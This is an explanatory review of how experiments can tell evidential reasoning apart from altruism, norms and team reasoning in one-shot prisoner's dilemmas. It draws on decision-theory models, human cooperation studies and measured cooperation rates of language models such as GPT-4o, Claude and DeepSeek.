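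For an evidential reasoner with an *s* of 0.4 who expects the co-player to defect if it doesn't follow her, cooperating is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1), or −0.2, in both games. The higher payoff makes no difference to her, since she never expects to defect against a cooperator. This test works best on a model that expects defection, because if each player expected the other to cooperate, the higher payoff would make defecting more attractive to both.

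### Two readings of a similarity score

Experimenters can try to set *s* directly by telling a model how similar its co-player is, but a score such as 60% is ambiguous. In their first prompt, Kundu and colleagues told the model only that it was a certain percentage similar to its opponent. Some models took this to be about style or values. Others took the score as the chance that the two answers were correlated, or that both players drew their answers from the same distribution. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to refer to how the two agents reason and reach conclusions.

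Even if a model takes the score to be about choices, it still needs an assumption about what the co-player does when their choices differ. According to Kundu and colleagues, models most often assume that the co-player then defects, as an independent rational player would. With a score of *s*, the rule is then *s*B > C. The researchers' own theory of similarity also uses the score this way.

A few models assume that the co-player otherwise does the opposite. The score is then *p*, the probability that the two choices match. Cooperating is worth *p*(B − C) − (1 − *p*)C, or *p*B − C, and defecting is worth (1 − *p*)B. The model should cooperate if

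(2*p* − 1)B > C.

The thresholds for the two readings are far apart, and the gap widens as the benefit grows. With C at 1 they are:

| Benefit B | Score is the chance that the co-player follows | Score is the chance that the choices match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 9 | 11% | 56% |

In the standard game, a model that follows EDT and sees a score of 60% should cooperate on the first reading and defect on the second. Raising the benefit makes the readings easier to tell apart, because the matching threshold never falls below 50%, however large the benefit. A model that cooperates at a score of 30% when B is 5 may be using the first reading, but it cannot be a purely self-interested reasoner using the second. An experimenter who considers only one of the two formulas could mistake a consistent evidential reasoner for an inconsistent one.

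### What choices across many games can identify

Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, work out how much an observer could learn from choices alone if she saw enough of them. They study players who act as if choosing an action makes an anonymous opponent more likely to choose it too. Each player has a degree of magical thinking, α, which is the probability she assigns to the opponent matching her choice. She assigns probability 1 − α to the opponent choosing independently. In a game with a fixed cost C and benefit B, she cooperates if αB > C, so α has the same role as *s*.

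The theory covers all prisoner's dilemmas. After rescaling, each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, and two numbers describe the rest of the game. The first, *x*, is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the second, *y*, is what she gains by defecting against a defector. Both are 1 in the standard game. The data are each player's preferred action in every such game.

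Daley and Sadowski impose five conditions, or axioms, on these choices:

- Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, changes nothing.
- A player's preference doesn't jump from strictly favouring one action to strictly favouring the other as the payoffs change gradually.
- A player who is willing to defect in one game strictly prefers to defect in any game where *x* or *y* is higher and neither is lower.
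- A player who prefers the same action in two games also prefers it in any game whose *x* and *y* lie on the line between them.
- Players who are more prone to defect are also more sensitive to *x*, relative to *y*.

They prove that, under a condition that leaves one equilibrium in each game, choices satisfy these axioms exactly when the magical-thinking model can account for them. The choices also uniquely determine each player's α and the share of players she believes have a lower α.

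For example, suppose a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting whenever *x* + *y* = 2. She is indifferent in the standard game, where the threshold is one half, so her α is 0.5. She is equally sensitive to *x* and *y*, so she expects half of her opponents to cooperate when they choose independently. A player from another population is indifferent whenever 3*x* + *y* = 4. She is also indifferent in the standard game, so her α is 0.5 too. But *x* matters three times as much to her as *y*, so she must expect three quarters of independent opponents to cooperate. We can therefore find a player's α from the games where *x* equals *y*, and what she expects of others from the other games.

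The axioms also exclude some rival explanations. The altruist in the earlier example violates the third axiom, because a higher *x* made her switch from defecting to cooperating. *Supplement to “Magical Thinking”* (Daley and Sadowski, 2016) proves that the standard models of altruism, dislike of inequality and reciprocity all conflict with the axioms, except where everyone always defects. The models of dislike of inequality and reciprocity conflict with them because players in these models cooperate only if they expect enough others to, so a small rise in the gains from defecting can make cooperation collapse.

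The choices cannot show whether a player is thinking magically. Daley and Sadowski treat magical thinking as an error about what one can influence, but they acknowledge that evidential reasoning is "observationally equivalent" to it in these games. A direct pleasure in cooperating could also produce the same choices, if it grew in proportion to the gain from mutual cooperation and did not depend on *x* or *y*. They find such a pleasure odd in people, but it is less odd in a language model, whose training may have rewarded it for favouring outcomes with large joint gains.

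The theorem is also harder to apply to models than to people. An experimenter would have to estimate preferences from sampled answers over many games. The first axiom may fail, since *More at Stake* reports that cooperation depends on the scale of the payoffs. However, Kundu and colleagues saw no qualitative change when they multiplied their payoffs by 3 and by 10. The theory also assumes that players differ in α and meet opponents drawn at random. This assumption fits a model that faces an unknown player better than one that knows it faces its copy.

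Still, the theory can be put to a demanding test, because the values estimated from prisoner's dilemmas determine its predictions for the same players in other games. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. They miss each other if both go to their own favourite or if both go to the other's. Those outcomes are equally bad, so a belief that the opponent will choose in the same way should have no effect. In hawk–dove, where each player can yield or fight and mutual fighting is the worst outcome, the same belief should make yielding more common than standard theory predicts. There is no reason to expect a general habit of being nice to produce this combination of results.

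### Changes that separate the explanations

Most experiments on language models use far fewer games, so they have to change more than the payoffs. The table lists seven such changes and what each explanation predicts for a model that was otherwise near the threshold for cooperating. It treats norms, personas and habits from repeated games as one explanation because their predictions are similar, and it assumes that players who expect others to cooperate also dislike inequality or want to reciprocate.

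| Change | Concern for the other's payoff | Norm, persona or habit | Team reasoning | Expecting others to cooperate | Evidential reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt states a stronger correlation between the choices | No change | No change, unless the wording is a cue | May rise if likeness suggests a team | No change if the expected rate is the same | Rises once *s*B > C |
| A copy replaces a stranger, with the same correlation | Rises if the concern is for copies | May rise | May rise | May rise if copies seem more cooperative | No change |
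| The benefit B rises | Rises once *w*B > C | Little change under a norm; may rise under a habit | No change | May rise | Rises once *s*B > C |
| The model learns that the co-player has already cooperated | No change | May rise if the norm is to return favours | No change | Rises | Falls to defection |
| New labels or a new story | Little change | Possibly a large change | Changes if they suggest or hide a team | Changes if they alter expectations | No change |
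| The prompt adds a score that is only random noise | No change | May rise if "similar" is a cue | May rise | No change | No change |
| The recipient has no choice, so cooperating is a one-sided gift | Still gives if *w*B > C | Gives if the norm covers gifts | Gives if the recipient counts as a teammate | Stops giving | Stops giving |

If a model misreads the payoffs, we can't firmly predict how most of these changes would affect its cooperation rate. Researchers can check for misreading by asking the model what each pair of choices pays, or by rearranging the payoff table.

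A prompt that introduces the co-player as a copy also implies that it will choose alike, so identity and correlation usually occur together. The second row separates them. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) reports that models cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy. This is evidence against a special concern for copies. It is weaker evidence against team reasoning, because a stranger who thinks like the model may also seem a natural teammate.

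A rise in cooperation with a stated similarity score is not decisive evidence of acausal coordination, since policies that cooperate only with similar players can make sense for purely causal reasons. In an example from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, two people each submit a policy to a game in which cooperating takes 1 point from the cooperator (C) and gives the other player 3 (B). Each policy receives the difference between the two policies' thresholds, plus random noise between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is at most its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, the policies always cooperate. If one person lowers hers to 0.9, her policy defects 20% of the time, which gains her 0.2 points on average. But because the policies now differ, the other one defects 10% of the time, which loses her 0.3 points. She therefore does better to keep her threshold at 1. Developers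 who train models in conditions like these could produce policies that respond to similarity without treating their own choices as evidence of what the other player will do.

### When the co-player's choice is already known

Telling the model that its co-player has already cooperated is a good way to separate EDT from altruism. An evidential reasoner then has no reason to cooperate, so in the standard game she defects and takes 2 points rather than 1. An altruist has the same reason to cooperate as before.

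Updateless theories, under which a player follows the policy it would have been best to commit to beforehand, can give a different answer from EDT here. Suppose two copies play the standard game in turn, and the second sees the first's choice. They can compare policies before either knows which turn it will have. If they cooperate in both positions, each gets 1. If they cooperate when first and defect when second, one gets −1 and the other gets 2, an average of 0.5. A model that follows the policy it would have chosen beforehand will therefore cooperate after seeing its copy cooperate, as an altruist would. To distinguish the two, the experimenter can replace the copy with a stranger whose choice had nothing to do with the model's policy. An altruist should still cooperate, but an updateless reasoner who cares only about her own points should defect.

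The order of moves can also distinguish literal magical thinking from evidential reasoning when neither player sees the other's choice. A literal magical thinker believes she can influence a choice her opponent has yet to make, so she should cooperate more when she moves first. An evidential reasoner treats her own choice as equally good evidence about her opponent's whether the opponent has already moved or not, so the order should not affect how much she cooperates. This is one of the few changes to the game for which Daley and Sadowski expect the two to behave differently.

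A random similarity score tests whether the word "similar" itself raises cooperation, but only if the model understands that the score carries no information. The right comparison is with the same prompt without a score. If the model cooperates more when given the score, this suggests that it is responding to the wording or has failed to see that the number is random. An evidential reasoner who made that mistake would also cooperate more.

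The one-sided gift can measure altruism before the main experiment. If a model won't give up 1 point so that a passive recipient gets 2, its *w* is probably below one half, and concern for others cannot by itself explain its cooperation in the standard game. Altruism could still contribute alongside evidential reasoning. An agent with both motives adds its own expected change in points, *s*B − C, to *w* times the other player's, B − *s*C, and cooperates if (*s* + *w*)B > (1 + *sw*)C. With both *s* and *w* at 0.3, the two sides are 1.2 and 1.09 in the standard game, so the agent cooperates, though neither motive would be enough alone. The table treats the explanations one at a time, but a real model may combine them.

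### How far a result should change one's mind

None of these tests is perfect, so it helps to ask how much more likely a result is under one explanation than under the others. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, that a model's cooperation comes from evidential reasoning. The model then cooperates with a correlated stranger and defects against an uncorrelated one. She thinks this result has a probability of 80% under evidential reasoning and 10% under the other explanations combined, so it is eight times as likely under evidential reasoning. Her odds become 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. If she had learned only that the model cooperates 90% of the time, and every explanation predicted this equally well, the probability would have stayed at 10%.

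The 10% for the rivals is an average, and the result can affect each rival differently. Suppose the researcher's initial 90% was split into 30% for team reasoning and 60% for trained norms, and the result had a probability of 20% under team reasoning and 5% under trained norms. After the result, team reasoning has a probability of 35% and trained norms 18%. The best next experiment would then distinguish evidential reasoning from team reasoning, for example by telling the model that its co-player has already cooperated. A second result eight times as likely under evidential reasoning as under the rivals on average would raise the probability of evidential reasoning from 47% to 88%, but only if that ratio still held given the first result. Repeating the first experiment with another prompt about similarity would add much less evidence, because a model that had responded to the word the first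 time would probably do so again.

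## Human experiments on one-shot cooperation

Psychologists also have to infer people's motives from their choices, and they have already tried several of the changes in the table of predictions. Some experiments vary whether players are told the co-player's choice, and others change only the order of moves or the name of the game.

### Hofstadter's survey of friends

In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as their one move against all nineteen others. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. A defector paired with a cooperator would get $5, and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would therefore earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter asked his friends not to consult anyone and to try only to earn as much money as possible for themselves (*Metamagical Themas*, 1985).

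Douglas Hofstadter expected most of the 20 players in his one-shot prisoner's dilemma to see that reasoning would lead them all to the same answer, and to cooperate because each would get $57 if everyone cooperated but only $19 if everyone defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15 each.

Even the cooperators disappointed Hofstadter, because they cooperated for reasons other than superrationality. One had tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about money gained by cooperating than by defecting, and another friend didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Someone who saw only the 30% cooperation rate could have mistaken them all for superrational players.

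Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's argument than most. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted, almost correctly, that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then defected, since defecting paid more however many cooperated. Hofstadter thought Buresh had stopped reasoning one step too early, but the earlier point about screening off partly supports Buresh. He had already used his inclination to predict the others, so he could learn little more about them from his final choice.

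Hofstadter's survey of his friends tests whether clever people find the superrational argument unprompted, and almost none of them did. It is a poor test of what they would do if they were sure the others reasoned the same way they did. Hofstadter later wished he had told them to set moral feelings aside and to assume that everyone was rational and had received the same instruction.

### Cooperation when the other's choice is unknown

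The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran the best-known experiment of this kind, which they published in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Eighty people played a series of prisoner's dilemmas on a computer for real payoffs. Each game was against a different unknown player, and nobody learned the results along the way. In some games, the computer told the player that she had been selected for a bonus and revealed what the other had chosen. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, give the cooperation rates:

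- 3% when players knew that the other had defected
- 16% when they knew that the other had cooperated
- 37% when they did not know

Plain altruism cannot produce this pattern, because an altruist has the same reason to cooperate whatever the co-player has done. Someone who wants to return favours should cooperate most when she knows that the co-player has cooperated. But players cooperated less than half as often when they knew this as when they did not know the co-player's choice.

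The argument also covers other motives that depend only on what the co-player does. A player who doesn't know the co-player's choice must give a probability to each option. If she simply combined what she would do in each case, her rate of cooperation would be a weighted average of the rates in the two known cases, between 3% and 16%. *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* (Busemeyer, Asano and Lu, 2025) gives 25% as the share showing the full reversal, in which a player defects in both known cases and cooperates in the unknown one.

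An evidential reasoner would behave in this way, because her choice is evidence about the co-player's only while she doesn't know what the co-player has chosen. Shafir and Tversky considered a similar explanation, which they called quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence the other player's without really believing that it can. They also offered the more general explanation that people who don't know the other player's choice often fail to think through each possibility. Once they know it, their own choice alone determines the outcome, and the reasons for defecting are plain.

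A gamble with no other player supports the general explanation that people are reluctant to think through each possible outcome when they do not know which has occurred. Ninety-eight students imagined that they had just played a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and decided whether to take it again. Sixty-nine percent accepted if they had won the first bet and 59% if they had lost it, but only 36% accepted if they did not yet know the result. Evidential reasoning cannot explain the drop, because a student's decision is not evidence of how the coin landed. The same reluctance could have raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

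Confusion might also explain the 37% cooperation rate. If confused players choose at random and everyone else cooperates in 3% to 16% of games, between 62% and 72% of players would have to be confused to produce that rate. That is a large share, but the three rates alone don't rule it out.

### Replications with weaker effects

Later experiments mostly reproduced the direction of the effect, though often not its size. In *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, Croson (1999) asked some players to predict the other player's choice instead of telling them what it was. Li and Taplin (2002) ran another replication. In *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects*, Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang (2006) collected these results and added their own experiment with 88 students. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent replication, with 72 students,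 in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*.

The last column of the table is the most useful for distinguishing altruism from evidential reasoning. It shows how many percentage points cooperation falls when players learn that their co-player has cooperated.

| Experiment | Co-player known to defect | Co-player known to cooperate | Unknown | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% | 21 |
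| Croson (predicted choices) | 33% | 68% | 70% | 2 |
| Li and Taplin | 17% | 34% | 40% | 6 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9% | 16% | 34% | 18 |
| Xin and colleagues | 20% | 30% | 36% | 6 |

Results also vary between individual games. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven prisoner's dilemmas, and players in only four of them defected less often when they didn't know the other player's choice than they did either when they knew the other had cooperated or when they knew the other had defected.

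Neither altruism nor evidential reasoning easily explains the result of the 2006 experiment. Busemeyer and colleagues truthfully told players that they faced computer agents, and the rates barely differed from the original ones. Players had little reason to care about a program's points or to think that it reasoned as they did. The researchers suggest that people may nevertheless treat a computer as like-minded, but habit or a failure to think through each possible case would explain the result more simply. Cox, Karam and Murphy, in *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, also compared one-shot play with and without a human counterpart. Cooperation was slightly lower without one, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they conclude that concern for others is not the main reason people cooperate.

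Xin and colleagues give altruism a larger role. More than a week before the games, they measured how each student divided money with a stranger. The more generous students cooperated more in all three conditions. They then fitted a model of choices and response times that separates a player's initial leaning from the preference that builds up during deliberation. Learning that the other player had defected made the initial leaning more selfish, but learning that the other player had cooperated did not change it. The small fall in cooperation in the second case therefore seems to come from deliberation, as one would expect if knowing the other's choice makes the case for defecting clearer.

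Croson's experiments also suggest that thinking about the other player matters. In one, 77.5% of players cooperated when they only had to choose, but 55% did when they first had to predict the other's choice. In the second, with different payoffs, the rates were 62.5% and 42.5%. Random guessing by confused players could not raise cooperation to 77.5%. Blanco and colleagues found the reverse effect in a game where the second player sees the first player's move before responding. Only 28% of first movers cooperated normally, compared with 55% of those who first predicted how second movers would behave. Cooperating was the better choice for first movers in that game, given how many second movers they expected to cooperate. In both games, asking for a prediction made people more likely to choose the move with the highest payoff if the other player's strategy is fixed. Since people tend towards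 the causal answer when prompted to think about the other player, those who cooperated without the prompt in Croson's experiments were probably not doing so because of a considered evidential argument.

### Acts chosen as signs of good news

Other experiments test the evidential motive without a prisoner's dilemma. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. They told some that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others that such people tolerate it less well. The students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been led to associate with a long life.

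Keeping an arm in cold water for a few more seconds doesn't make anyone live longer, so the experiment resembles the smoking lesion problem. Functional decision theory (FDT) gives no reason to change how long one tolerates the water, because the heart does not implement anyone's decision procedure. If the students chose their behaviour because of what it indicated about their hearts, they acted more like followers of evidential decision theory (EDT).

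But the participants may not have chosen this behaviour knowingly. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, treat such behaviour as a way to send oneself a favourable signal. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, argue that it depends on vagueness, which lets people regard an action they control as something they merely observe about themselves. They tested the idea in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. A choice between two labelled buttons is much less vague than how long one can bear cold water, so the cold-water result is harder to extend to a prisoner's dilemma.

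Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment is closer to the twin game. In it, 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Under the first theory, a student who voted could imagine that like-minded people would vote too, while under the second, her vote was no evidence of how the election would go. A vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but more students said they would vote under the first. A general sense of civic duty cannot explain the difference. Team reasoning might, because a theory about the turnout of like-minded people also invites a student to think of them as being on her side. The students also reported only what they intended to do.

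### Whether the co-player has already moved

At the end of his letter, Hofstadter asked his friends to imagine that all the others had sent in their answers a week earlier, and asked whether this would change their own. He thought it should not, because a superrational player should expect the others' sealed answers to match whatever answer her own reasoning leads to.

Morris, Sim and Girotto (1998), in *Distinguishing Sources of Cooperation in the One-Round Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the order of moves to test why players cooperate. Their earlier chapter, *Time of decision, ethical obligation, and causal illusion* (1995), had named ethical obligation and causal illusion as possible reasons. A player under a causal illusion believes she can influence a choice the other player has yet to make, like the literal magical thinker described earlier. Players cooperated more when the other player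 had yet to move, and Morris and colleagues concluded that part of the cooperation rested on an illusion of control.

This is evidence against a purely evidential explanation, since the order of moves should not matter to an evidential reasoner. It doesn't rule out evidential reasoning in the players who still cooperated when the other had already moved. This inference also assumes players understood that the second mover would not see the first move. If they thought the second mover would see it, their sense of control would have been an ordinary and possibly correct expectation about how the other would respond. *Reluctance to initiate cooperation* (2025) studies this kind of control in the sequential game and defines it as the belief that the other will reciprocate one's cooperation.

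### Projection and perceived similarity

The psychologist Joachim Krueger and his colleagues explain much one-shot cooperation by social projection, the tendency to expect others to act as one does oneself. A player expects the other to make whichever choice she is considering. She prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so she cooperates. On this account, ordinary people follow the evidential argument without needing to know any decision theory.

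The main evidence is that cooperators expect more cooperation than defectors do. In Croson's two experiments, the correlations between players' choices and their predictions were 0.48 and 0.30. These correlations don't show whether the choice or the expectation came first. Robyn Dawes's review *Social dilemmas* treats having some reason to believe that others will not defect as a condition of cooperating, so the expectation comes before the choice. But a player may also choose first, for any reason, and then form an expectation that fits. A defector can excuse herself by supposing that everyone defects, and a cooperator will feel less foolish if she expects others to cooperate too.

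An experiment by Tesar (2020), which Busemeyer, Asano and Lu describe, varied whether players first predicted the other player's move or chose their own. When players predicted first, 39% predicted cooperation and 42% cooperated. When they chose first, 65% cooperated and 52% predicted cooperation. So expectations seem to shift to fit a choice already made. However, the correlation between predictions and choices was weaker when the choice came first (0.26 against 0.36), which one would not expect if people simply inferred their predictions from their choices.

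The published figures imply that, among the players who chose first, about 62% of cooperators and 34% of defectors expected cooperation, a gap of 28 points. In the standard game, EDT recommends cooperating only if the gap is more than 50 points. The comparison is imperfect because the figures come from different people, while EDT depends on how one person's expectation would vary with her own choice. Still, projection of this strength would justify cooperating only in games with a larger benefit.

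Ilan Fischer made the role of the payoffs explicit in a theory he published in 2009, called subjective expected relative similarity. It predicts that a player cooperates when the probability she gives to both players choosing alike exceeds a threshold set by the game. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. The threshold is then

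(T − S) / (T − S + R − P).

The threshold is 3/4 in the standard game, the same as for EDT with a twin. It is 5/7, or about 71%, in Hofstadter's game and 2/3 in an example from Busemeyer and colleagues with payoffs of 25, 20, 10 and 5. Fischer tested the theory in two experiments and reported that perceived similarity and the game's threshold together predicted cooperation.

The threshold makes this a better test than a finding that people cooperate more with those who resemble them, but it still doesn't isolate evidential reasoning. People tend to like those they find similar and to see them as part of their own group. If a player cares more about a co-player who is more similar to her, her cooperation will rise with both similarity and the benefit, as the theory predicts. To isolate evidential reasoning, an experimenter would need to hold liking constant while changing how well one choice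 predicts the other. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden's matching design makes a different distinction, between players who agree because they are alike and players who are trying to agree.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma of several rounds, calling it the Wall Street Game for some and the Community Game for others. The rules and payoffs were the same. In the first round, about a third of players cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two thirds in the Community Game. Acquaintances had nominated the students as likely cooperators or defectors, but these nominations did not predict who cooperated. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots, also found that the name had a large effect.

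This is the standard demonstration of a cue effect. The game's name changed cooperation by about 30 percentage points. Learning that the co-player had cooperated had a smaller effect in every experiment in the earlier table. The players expected further rounds, so even the first-round figures don't come from a true one-shot game.

Tore Ellingsen and colleagues later found a similar effect in an anonymous prisoner's dilemma played once, using the names Community Game and Stock Market Game. The effect vanished when the players moved in sequence and the second could see the first's choice. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that the name changes what players expect of each other. If the word "community" had simply made people want to cooperate, it should have worked in the sequential game too. A cue can act through beliefs about the co-player, which makes its effect harder to distinguish from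 evidential reasoning. An experimenter who tells a model that its co-player is "similar" may change the model's estimate of how often the co-player cooperates, as well as the correlation between their choices that she meant to change.

### Using these designs with language models

Several of the difficulties above come from working with people. Xin and colleagues' students each played 150 games against opponents who did not exist, and some may have settled into a habit or grown suspicious. A language model starts each run with no memory of the previous one unless the experimenter puts it in the prompt. The experimenter can therefore give the same model all three of Shafir and Tversky's conditions without one affecting another. She can also describe the co-player truthfully, and can pair the model with a copy that has the same weights and prompt, whereas Hofstadter could only assure his friends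 that they were all about equally bright.

With 80 independent choices, a cooperation rate of 37% has a margin of error of about 11 points, and with 5,000 the margin falls to just over 1 point. But Shafir and Tversky's players were 80 different people, while 5,000 runs of one model on one prompt measure a single policy very precisely. Another wording may give a quite different rate. The effect of the game's name suggests that an experimenter should use many of those runs to test other wordings and other models.

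The main new difficulty is that language models have probably been trained on descriptions of these experiments. Hofstadter's column and his argument for cooperating are online, and textbooks give both the payoffs he used and the case for defecting. A model that recognises the game may repeat either answer. It could also reproduce the pattern of cooperating only under uncertainty because it has learned that people behave this way. New payoffs and an unfamiliar story make recognition less likely. Varying the benefit and the stated correlation together also helps, because a model that was only imitating the published results would not be expected to switch at the threshold that EDT gives for each new game.

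## Cooperation rates when models know nothing about the other player

The simplest experiments give a language model the rules and payoffs of a game but no description of the other player. Cooperation rates range from almost zero to 100%, and the same model can be near either extreme depending on the prompt.

### The CoopEval baseline

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared arrangements that help models cooperate, such as repeated play and binding contracts. Its baseline was four games without any of these arrangements. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned in writing and one that answered immediately.

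The prompt described a decision-making game with another player and instructed the model to maximise its own points. It left out the name of the game and called the options A0 and A1. The model gave a probability for each option, and the software then sampled one option using those probabilities. The prisoner's dilemma used the standard payoffs with 1 point added to every cell, so the thresholds calculated earlier still apply.

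The other games also set private gain against the total:

- In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is split equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 points more and the other gets 2 points less.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns without seeing the first decision.

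The average score across the four games was 0.072, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. This score measures points, not the cooperation rate, but the two are equal in the prisoner's dilemma because each act of cooperation adds exactly 1 point to the pair's total. The score in that game was 0.097, so players cooperated about 10% of the time.

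Nearly all of that cooperation came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time. One player in six cooperating at that rate is enough to bring the average to 8%. The newer models almost always defected, consistent with the result from Kundu and colleagues described earlier. Tewolde and colleagues ran each pairing only three times, so the rates for single models are rough, but the gap between GPT-4o and the rest is too large for this to matter much.

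GPT-4o's cooperation doesn't look like kindness or coordination either. In some answers it identified the option that was better whatever the other player did, but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Randomising helps in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent gains by guessing the player's move, but in a prisoner's dilemma it only lowers the player's score.

### The same game with different wording

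Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found far more cooperation in a game with the same structure as the CoopEval prisoner's dilemma and payoffs 100 times as large. Two players start with 100 points each, and each chooses whether to keep them or give them all to the other, who receives double. The researchers ran each model 100 times and compared four models with counterparts that reason at length before answering.

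They also ran a dictator game, in which the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who makes no choice. The last two columns give the partner's average share.

| Models (without and with reasoning) | Cooperation without | Cooperation with | Share given without | Share given with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% | 3% | 47% | 30% |
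| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% | 49% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100% | 96% | 41% | 32% |

GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's runs, compared with about half in CoopEval. The prompts differ in several ways that could explain this. Their prompt described the cooperative option as giving, set no goal, and asked for a choice instead of probabilities. It also described future interaction as "uncertain", which a model could take to mean that the game might continue. Since the prompts differ in all these ways at once, the comparison doesn't show which differences mattered.

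A habit of sharing could explain why GPT-4o cooperated. In the dictator game, the other player makes no choice, so an evidential reasoner has no reason to give anything, yet GPT-4o split the points equally in 99% of runs. This habit doesn't carry over to the prisoner's dilemma in every model, though. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost as much as GPT-4o in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3% of prisoner's dilemmas.

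DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 23% of runs of a four-player public goods game, up from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma. Each contribution of 100 points was doubled and split equally among the players, so the contributor lost 50 points and the other three gained 150 in total. An altruist contributes if she values others' points at more than one third of her own, compared with one half in the prisoner's dilemma. An evidential reasoner who thinks the others are all equally likely to follow her contributes if that probability is more than one third, again compared with one half. Altruism and evidential reasoning therefore explain the rise equally well, as expected from the earlier algebra.

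### What written reasoning changes

The drop from GPT-4o's 95% to o1's 16% may not be due to reasoning alone, because the two models also differ in training. Li and Shirado came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by having GPT-4o write out its steps in the four-player game. It contributed in 96% of runs when it answered directly and in 33% when it had to write fifteen steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered the rate by 58%.

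These instructions may have done more than give the model time to think. In one run, GPT-4o's list of steps ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest, although the prompt set no such goal. A request to reconsider can also suggest that the first answer was wrong.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in seven open models, each playing against itself. In a condition where players saw no record of earlier rounds, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma without written reasoning. With written reasoning, they cooperated in 36% and 54% of rounds, respectively.

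The researchers treat these rounds as independent one-shot games because the players had no history to react to. But the models were told that they were playing repeatedly with the same player, that there was a 99% chance of another round, and that they should maximise their long-run payoff. This gave them an ordinary reason to cooperate that a one-shot game lacks, so the perfect cooperation is less surprising and the drop in cooperation is more surprising.

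Quick cooperation in these models is most likely a trained default, and reasoning probably leads them to compare the payoffs and notice that defecting yields more. This doesn't show that the models reason causally, because evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends defecting against a player whose choice has no known connection with one's own. Testing a model against a player it knows to be its copy would be informative, because more reasoning should then raise cooperation in an evidential reasoner and lower it in a causal one.

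Reasoning also doesn't always reduce cooperation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated in 96% of runs with extended thinking. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a repeated public goods game in which players could pay to punish or reward one another. Every reasoning model contributed less on average than any of the models not built for reasoning. For example, o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens out of 20, while Llama 3.3 70B averaged 18.7. But o3-mini's average rose from 9.3 to 12.6 as its reasoning setting went from low to high.

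A model can also defect without writing any reasoning, as Gemini 3 Flash did in CoopEval. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train all their models on reasoning produced by earlier ones. If so, defection in these games may have become a habit, as cooperation was for GPT-4o.

### Differences between developers and generations

The widest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, covers 25 models from seven developers. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which developer made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model.

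Players in this repeated prisoner's dilemma meet for ten rounds, know this in advance, and see everything that has happened so far. The cooperation rates are therefore evidence of the dispositions that training produces, but little evidence of how a model reasons when it plays once.

Cooperation rates also depend on the opponents. The most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, and each pairing was run once. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Its overall rate was 71.5%, but it would have been much lower against more hostile opponents.

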